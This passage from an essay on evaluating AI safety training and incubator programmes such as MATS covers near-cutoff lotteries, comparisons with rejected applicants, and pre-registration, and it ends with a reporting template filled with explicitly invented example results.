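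*Mentors won't accept a lottery.* MATS mentors are volunteers, and Kidd says the best want to work only with the most promising applicants. MATS can't make them take anyone else. Incubators whose own staff choose the cohort don't have this problem. A near-miss comparison also avoids it, because it doesn't change who is chosen.

Even MATS could run a small lottery by giving mentors the option to declare ties. If a mentor said they would be equally happy with either of two people, the matching process would pick one at random.

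A lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff should also make little difference to how promising the admitted group is. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the lowest 25 admitted were on average 0.08 standard deviations more promising than the highest 25 rejected. Filling those 25 places at random from all 50 would lower the average promise of the people who got them by 0.04 standard deviations. Some applicants would still feel that a draw was unfair, and the programme owes all applicants a clear warning before they apply.

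Following up rejected applicants might benefit mentors by helping to show whether a coding test used in selection is useful. In three MATS cohorts, according to the unsigned analysis, scores on the test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The analysis recommends relying less on the test. But people with low scores got in only if something else about them was impressive, which could hide a real link between coding skill and performance.

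Rejected applicants join other programmes or apply again. *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. If someone who was narrowly rejected gets the same help a year later, comparing them with accepted applicants makes the programme look less effective than it is.

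The study should keep everyone in the group that the first decision put them in, and record every programme they join. If all admitted applicants take part and 30% of near misses find equally good help elsewhere, the gap between the groups reflects only 70% of the effect of getting help. A gap of 14 points would then mean an effect of $14/0.7=20$ points. The field would lose the 14 points if this incubator closed and the others had room for its applicants, and something closer to the 20 points if they all closed. Detecting the smaller gap would also require about twice as many people ($1/0.7^2$).

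An incubator that evaluates itself could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were good. Publishing the plan first makes this harder to hide, because readers will expect the results by a certain date. Better still, the incubator could give the frozen list of applicants to an outside researcher before anyone looks up what happened to them.

### A one-page report to replace attendee counts

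The template below includes invented results for the cohort in the Bayesian example. A programme could fill in most of the template from its existing records, and blank lines would show readers what the programme doesn't know.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Main outcome, comparison group and publication date | Organisation operating 18 months after decisions on 1 September 2025; plan published 1 February 2027 |
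| Selection | Numbers who applied, reached the final, got in and finished | 240, 30, 11, 10 teams |
| Comparison group | Who they are and how the programme chose them | The 11 rejected finalists with the highest ranks |
| Tracing | Share found in each group; agreement between coders | 11 of 11 in both; coders agreed on 95% of decisions |
| Main outcome | Raw counts for both groups | 7 of 11 admitted, 4 of 11 near misses |
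| Estimated effect | Gap and 95% range | 27 points, from −13 to 67 |
| Combined with earlier forecasts | Estimate, and chance that the effect is large enough to justify the cost | 13 points; 64% chance of at least 10 |
| Outsiders' forecasts | Corrected forecast for admitted teams if rejected, and what happened | 45% forecast, 64% operating |
| Timing | Typical months from decision to founding; date of next check | 5 for admitted teams, 9 for near misses; next check September 2028 |
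| Other help | Share of each group that joined another programme | 2 of 11 admitted, 4 of 11 near misses |
| Supporting outcomes | Staff, independent funding and expert ratings for both groups | 14 staff v 6; 5 funded v 3; average rating 4.1 v 3.6 out of 10 |
| Displacement | Staff and money that came from elsewhere in AI safety; employers' answers about whom they would otherwise have hired | 6 of 14 staff; $1.2 million of $2 million; no employers asked |
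| Closures and harm | Organisations that closed, and why; founders who regret taking part | 4 teams not operating, 2 of which never launched; 1 founder regrets leaving a job |
| Full cost | Total, including staff time, and cost per additional organisation | $1.1 million; about $750,000 each if the effect is 13 points |
| Conflicts of interest | Who did the work, who paid and who can check the data | Outside researcher, paid by the programme; coded data available on request |
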